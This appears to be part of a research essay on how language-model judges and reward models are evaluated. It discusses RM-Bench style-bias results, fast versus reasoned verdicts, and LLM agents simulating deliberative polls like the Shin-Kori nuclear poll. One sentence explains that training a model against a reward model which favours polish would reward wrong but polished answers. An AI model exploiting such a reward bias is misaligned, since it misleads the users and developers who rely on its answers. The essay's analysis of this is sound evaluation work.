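For each question, the researchers obtained a correct and a flawed response and produced each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy pairs the correct response is more polished, in Normal pairs both responses have the same style, and in Hard pairs the flawed response is more polished. The table shows four of the models they tested. The last row is a calculation for a rule that always picks the more polished response and guesses when the styles are the same.

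| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Always the more polished response | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The model with the best average scored 23.5 points below that average on the Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. The last two models have nearly the same average, but their scores on the Hard pairs differ by 35 points.

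RM-Bench is enriched with pairs where style misleads, which are as common in it as pairs where style helps. If style misled in only one pair in ten, and the other nine were Easy, Skywork would score 84.8% and Nemotron 78.5%. Nemotron would overtake Skywork only if style misled in more than about 46% of the pairs. A developer who tests on ordinary pairs would therefore choose Skywork, then train a language model to maximise Skywork's scores. That training would reward polish, even in responses that are wrong.

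Hard pairs test whether a judge can resist one kind of first impression. They differ from change cases because the correct response is fixed in advance, and a quick judge may get a Hard pair right immediately.

### Does written reasoning help?

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, in thinking and non-thinking modes. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RewardBench, an older test, as pairs of responses, one preferred and one inferior. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to judge either with its first token or after writing out its reasoning.

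Neither group appears to report change recall against the model's own quick answer, nor do the other studies described here. But the two accuracy figures limit the possible change rate. Each pair has only two possible verdicts, so the change rate is at least the difference in accuracy. It is at most the sum of the quick and slow judges' error rates, which it reaches when they never make a mistake on the same pair.

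| Model and test | Quick | Slow | Possible change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1–9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 19–61% |
| Qwen3-4B, Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 4–28% |
| Qwen3-4B, Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 19–27% |
| Wu and colleagues' 8B model, RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 4–21% |
| Wu and colleagues' 8B model, RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 8–32% |

In the Reasoning category, a model that copied the fast verdicts would match between 73% and 81% of the slow ones. For Chat Hard, which contains deliberately tricky pairs, the range is too wide to be useful. The researchers could replace these ranges with exact counts by comparing the two verdicts for each pair.

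Reasoning also made Jayarao and colleagues' judge harder to mislead. When another model padded the worse response with extra words, the judge's consistency averaged 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. But the smallest model scored below 50% on the Chat Hard and Safety pairs in both modes. On Safety, a written list of criteria helped the 4B model more than reasoning did, raising its accuracy to 95.3%. A quick judge can use general rules such as following a list or ignoring order.

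Wu and colleagues found that among open models, those that reason in writing do better on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, while scalar models do better on the Easy ones. An average over all pairs therefore understates the advantage of reasoning when the worse answer looks better. Ordinary tests can miss this problem almost entirely. In *Think Twice* (2025), a scalar model scored 95.1% on RewardBench but only 70.9% on RM-Bench. Writing out reasoning isn't enough by itself, though, since small reasoning models did worse on average than even the weaker scalar ones.

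Better training data can close much of the gap. Wu and colleagues list a newer scalar model from the Skywork series, trained on 20 million annotations, that scores 82.6% on RM-Bench without writing any reasoning. That is 12.5 points above the best average in Liu and colleagues' original test. On *RMGAP* (2026), a test with controlled styles and more varied preferences, the best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs. Scalar models best balanced accuracy and consistency on that test, and generative models did much worse on writing tasks.

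Wu and colleagues also built a hybrid that writes out its reasoning only when two measures of confidence in the quick verdict are both low. It scored 87.9% on RM-Bench, against 88.2% for reasoning every time, and used 22% fewer tokens. The small loss suggests that reasoning adds little net accuracy when the quick verdict is confident. Reasoning could still correct many mistakes in those cases, if it also makes almost as many correct verdicts wrong.

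### From machines to people

Yu and colleagues could use a majority vote to remove chance errors from a slow verdict, but a person can't deliberate on the same question eight times from scratch. A developer who studies people therefore usually has only one verdict per person and question, which includes any chance errors.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, the student is also the same model as the deliberator, with the same knowledge and habits, while a predictor of human verdicts has to learn about someone else's knowledge and habits. Llama-2's quick judgments had an unusually simple fault. Its verdict on MT-bench depended on the order of the responses in 81% of pairs, so one rule could correct many of them. People's faults are presumably less extreme, and when people changed their minds in the two-response experiments, they did so in both directions and their accuracy improved only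 slightly.

The biggest difference is that people who research a political claim may change their verdict because of a source the predictor hasn't been given. Yu and colleagues' slow methods used only the question and the network, so whatever changed the verdict was already in one of them.

The distinction between rules and fresh work probably applies to people. A student who learns to discount a lecturer's confident manner can apply that correction to every lecture, and a predictor could learn it from examples. But tracing a lecture's sources teaches the student about that lecture only, and a predictor can't carry that correction over to the next one.

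## Simulated citizens and the Shin-Kori nuclear poll

A researcher can have language models act out a deliberation instead of training a model to predict the verdict directly. Each copy of the model plays one citizen, the copies discuss the question, and the researcher counts their final answers. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a real citizens' panel that considered in 2017 whether to finish building two South Korean nuclear reactors. The real panel favoured finishing them throughout its deliberation, but the simulated debates of all six models ended with a majority for abandoning them. The panel's first survey result would have predicted its verdict better than any of the simulations.

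### Four surveys in three months

In June 2017, President Moon Jae-in announced a public debate on reactors 5 and 6 at Shin-Kori, and construction stopped two weeks later. The public process ran from July 24 to October 20 (Kim and Yim, 2018, *Compensation to Local Residents*). According to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*, the committee in charge interviewed 20,006 people by phone and then invited 500 to deliberate.

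According to Participedia, an online record of such exercises, 478 people attended an orientation in September and then received a 70-page sourcebook by post. Each side had written a chapter arguing its case. After a three-day session in mid-October, 471 people voted. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) adds that they heard lectures by competing experts, asked questions and talked in small groups.

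This format is called a deliberative poll. According to *Why deliberative polling?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article about the Shin-Kori poll, it is meant to find out which opinions the public would hold if people had a proper chance to consider an issue. The organisers survey the same people before and after deliberation, so they collect something close to a fast judgment and a deliberated verdict from each person.

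Jang and colleagues use three of the four surveys. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after the three-day session. The official result was 59.5% for resuming and 40.5% against. These figures probably come from a question that offered only the two sides, because they add up to 100% even though 3.3% of the panel were still undecided in the final survey.

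### Six language models take the panel's place

The committee released the individual answers to its first survey. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from these records, which they sampled to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. An agent is a copy of the model with instructions to answer as a particular citizen. Its instructions gave the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but normally not the respondent's opinion of the reactors. The experiment had three stages:

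1. The agent answers the survey.
2. It reads a short summary of each side's arguments and answers again.
3. It debates with five other agents for three rounds. Each agent speaks once per round after reading everything said so far, and answers the survey privately after each round.

The researchers also ran two variations on the debate. In a *sealed monologue*, each agent sees only its own earlier remarks. In the other, they tell each agent its respondent's real first answer just before it first speaks. The table gives the share who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side.

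| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate, told first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
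| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 52.8% |

The agents' answers were already wrong before they read the arguments, with initial support for the reactors ranging from 29% to 89%. Reading the arguments made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five of the six models, in one case by 28 points. The agents did mostly reproduce which groups were more supportive of nuclear power. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model.

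Prior exposure to the poll's result doesn't seem to explain the models' errors. When asked directly, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. But when the researchers gave the plant a fictional name, no model's predictions moved more than two points closer to the panel, and three models' predictions moved further away.

The simulation was much simpler than the real event. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each instead of a 70-page book, and had no moderators or experts to question. The researchers also switched off the models' written reasoning. A fuller simulation might do better, though it would first have to correct the agents' starting opinions.

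### Repeating the first survey

The copy baseline here predicts that the panel's final share will equal its first, 57.0%, and is off by 2.2 points. The simulated debates are off by 10 to 29 points. The best simulation of any kind, GPT-4.1-mini given the respondents' first answers, predicts 53.8% and is off by 5.4 points.

That simulation owes most of its success to copying. Between 30% and 49% of the agents that received a first answer had chosen the other side after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100% of those ended on the side the researchers had given them. The other agents received nothing, because their respondents had been undecided. They made up 35.8% of the total. If every agent that received a side kept it, that group split 57 to 43, exactly like its respondents. Let u be the share for resuming among the remaining agents. For GPT-4.1-mini,

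0.642 × 57.0 + 0.358 × u = 53.8,

which gives a u of about 48%. The same sum gives 18 to 45% for the other models. On this assumption, the copied answers were fine and the error came from the agents that had to make up their own minds. Assuming that undecided people would split like everybody else, as the copy baseline in effect does, would have been more accurate.

The copy baseline won because the panel's share hardly moved, but it doesn't explain why the share was so stable. If the panel had instead swung to 45%, the baseline would have missed by 12 points, and four of the six simulated debates would have come within five. Those simulations would have looked impressive, but they would have been no better at representing deliberation, because their agents would have behaved the same way.

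Scoring only the change in share sets aside the models' wrong starting point. The panel's share rose by 2.2 points from the first survey to the last. DeepSeek's rose by 1.9, which is closer than the copier's zero. But the other five models' changes ranged from −46 to +6 points, and with six results spread so widely, one close match is weak evidence. DeepSeek's share also changed at different stages, rising by 5.3 points after reading and falling by 3.4 in debate, while the panel's rose by 2.3 and then stayed level.

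### Agents that talk to themselves

The simulated citizens often change their minds more readily than people do. To find out why, Jang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on questions such as whether South Korea should protect the environment mainly through penalties or through voluntary efforts. Each debate had six agents, three on each side. Across the six models, 41 to 50% of agents changed sides during the debate, compared with 39 to 44% in the sealed monologue, where an agent heard nobody else.

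Many rooms that started split three against three ended unanimous, which means half their agents switched sides. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms reached similar results whether all the agents had started on one side, all on the other, or half on each. The agents seem to drift towards the model's default answer, whatever the others say. Hearing the others did have a small effect, as a GPT-6-sol agent's final answer differed between debate and monologue 4.6 percentage points more often than between two runs of the same monologue.

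In the re-ask control, the researchers repeated the survey with no discussion in between, and 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers still changed, with a range of 5 to 30% across the models. The models ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model choose its most probable wording each time. These changes left the rooms close to an even split, so they can't explain the drift to one side, but they would inflate any count of individual changes of mind.

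How often the agents change their minds also depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt didn't remind them of the side they had chosen in the survey, 48% of GPT-6-sol agents left it. A one-line reminder before their first turn reduced this to zero, and to 15% or less in the other models. A developer could therefore probably adjust the wording until the agents changed their minds as often as people do, without making them any better at predicting which people change theirs.

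Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem. The language models that graded the discussions on reasoning, respect and responses to earlier points rated those in which nobody changed their mind at least as highly as lively ones. The monologues also scored at least as well as the debates for reasoning and respect.

In another test, the researchers showed each nuclear-poll agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label identifying the argument's source. With no source given, 75% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. When the argument was attributed to an expert, 34% switched, and when it was attributed to another participant, 18% did. When it was presented as the agent's own previous remark, 93% switched. A simulated discussion consists mostly of remarks by other participants, the source that led the fewest agents to switch in this test.

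Other simulations have shown a much larger effect of discussion. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the real first answers of people in 100 groups that had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Without written reasoning, the agents reached full agreement in 31% of groups when they couldn't see one another's messages and in 87% when they could. With written reasoning, the figures were 91% and 100%. Of the human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% reached full agreement. The sealed monologue can therefore give opposite results for different models and tasks, so researchers need to run it each time. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) builds it into the measurement by subtracting the movement in a run without discussion.

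### What a steady total can hide

The panel's share moved by only 0.1 points during the three-day session, but changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as in the comparisons of hurried and unhurried groups. The share also leaves out undecided members, so combining it with the undecided figures gives a fuller picture.

| Share of the whole panel | First survey | Final survey | Change |
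|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 36.6% | 57.2% | +20.6 |
| Halt | 27.6% | 39.5% | +11.9 |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% | −32.5 |

A net 32.5% of the panel left the undecided group, so at least that many people changed their answer, if we count "undecided" as an answer. A forecast that everyone would repeat their first answer was wrong about all of these people, even though it missed the share for resuming by only 2.2 points.

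The totals don't limit how many people could have switched sides. They are consistent with nobody switching and the undecided breaking almost two to one for resuming, but also with everyone who started with an opinion switching and most of the undecided choosing to resume. The second possibility is absurd, but ruling it out takes knowledge of people. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes the committee's chairman as saying that many people in their 20s and 30s "changed their views", which could mean that they switched sides or that they had been undecided and then chose one.

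Individual answers to the later surveys would settle the matter, but the committee didn't release them. Even with them, Jang and colleagues couldn't simply compare each agent with its person, because they drew their records from the larger phone survey and an agent's respondent may not have been on the panel. Change recall and change precision can't be calculated for this poll.

The simulations show that many agents can change their answers while the overall result moves little. In DeepSeek's debate, the share for resuming fell by 3.4 points after the agents read the summaries, but 28% of the agents changed their answer. About 16% of all agents must have moved from resuming to halting, and 12% the other way.

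Real deliberation also changes how people rank relative to one another in their support for a proposal, while overall support stays fairly stable. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two online deliberative polls held with Meta, one on the metaverse with 6,342 participants and one on generative AI with 1,529. Participants rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating. For every pair of participants, the researchers checked whether the one who was more favourable before was still more favourable afterwards. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that reversed it. If everyone moves up by one point, tau is 1 because every pair keeps its order, and if half the pairs reverse, it is 0.

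Both polls had a control group that only answered the same two surveys, so this group serves as a re-ask control for people. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2.

| | Tau, took part | Tau, control | Pairs reversed, took part | Pairs reversed, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 poll | 0.248 | 0.296 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 2023 poll | 0.327 | 0.385 | 33.7% | 30.8% |

Deliberation increased the reshuffling very consistently, on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of drifting together. But the effect is small, because more than nine-tenths as many pairs of people swapped order among those who had only answered the survey twice. Some of these swaps are an artefact of the method, which orders people with equal ratings arbitrarily, so a one-point move can count as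 a swap. Still, a model that predicted every swap among the participants would mostly be predicting changes that happen without deliberation.

### Scoring simulations person by person

Some deliberative polls have published the individual answers that Shin-Kori lacks. America in One Room brought together 526 US voters in 2019, and their answers from before and after the event are public. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, built an agent for each voter from 13 personal details, such as age, party and income. They surveyed the agents, gave them balanced briefing material and surveyed them again. The table gives the average change on five questions about people in the opposing party. Answers are on a scale of 0 to 10, and a rise means more hostility. Three of the models simulated only 100 of the voters. The second row and the last column contain calculated values.

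| | Average change | Distance from the real voters |
|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | – |
| Copying the first answer | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

Copying the initial opinions comes closest here too. Wali and Tayyab classify DeepSeek's near-zero change as a failure they call rigidity, but its average is closer to the voters' than that of any model whose opinions shifted. When they replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini agents became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in real people who had discussed politics.

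Wali and Tayyab had each voter's answers but compare the size of the changes by group. A simulation could match a group's average exactly and still change the wrong people. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), for example, simulated people with extreme views changed their attitudes more than simulated moderates did, while real people with extreme views changed less than real moderates. The simulated people also changed too little overall.

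It is hard to find a study that predicts how each person's opinion changes and reports how much better it does than copying their first answer. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In that study, 2,788 Americans each discussed one of 107 topics in groups of four and privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 before and after. An agent for each person received that person's real first rating and reasons, then took part in a simulated discussion. One score compares each agent's change with the real person's. On that score, the error from copying the first rating is the average size of the human change, so this baseline is easy to calculate from the public data.

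Their figures for whole groups allow a rough comparison. Discussion reduced the spread (standard deviation) of private ratings within a human group by 0.10 on average. The agents of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reduced it by 0.34, and by 0.06 after the researchers trained the model on what people had written in other groups. The model's distance from the human average therefore fell from 0.24 to 0.04. A copier, which never changes the spread, is 0.10 away. The trained model beats copying on this measure, but about 70% of its improvement could have come from making the agents keep their initial ratings. The group averages can't show whether the agents that still changed their ratings represented the people who changed their minds.
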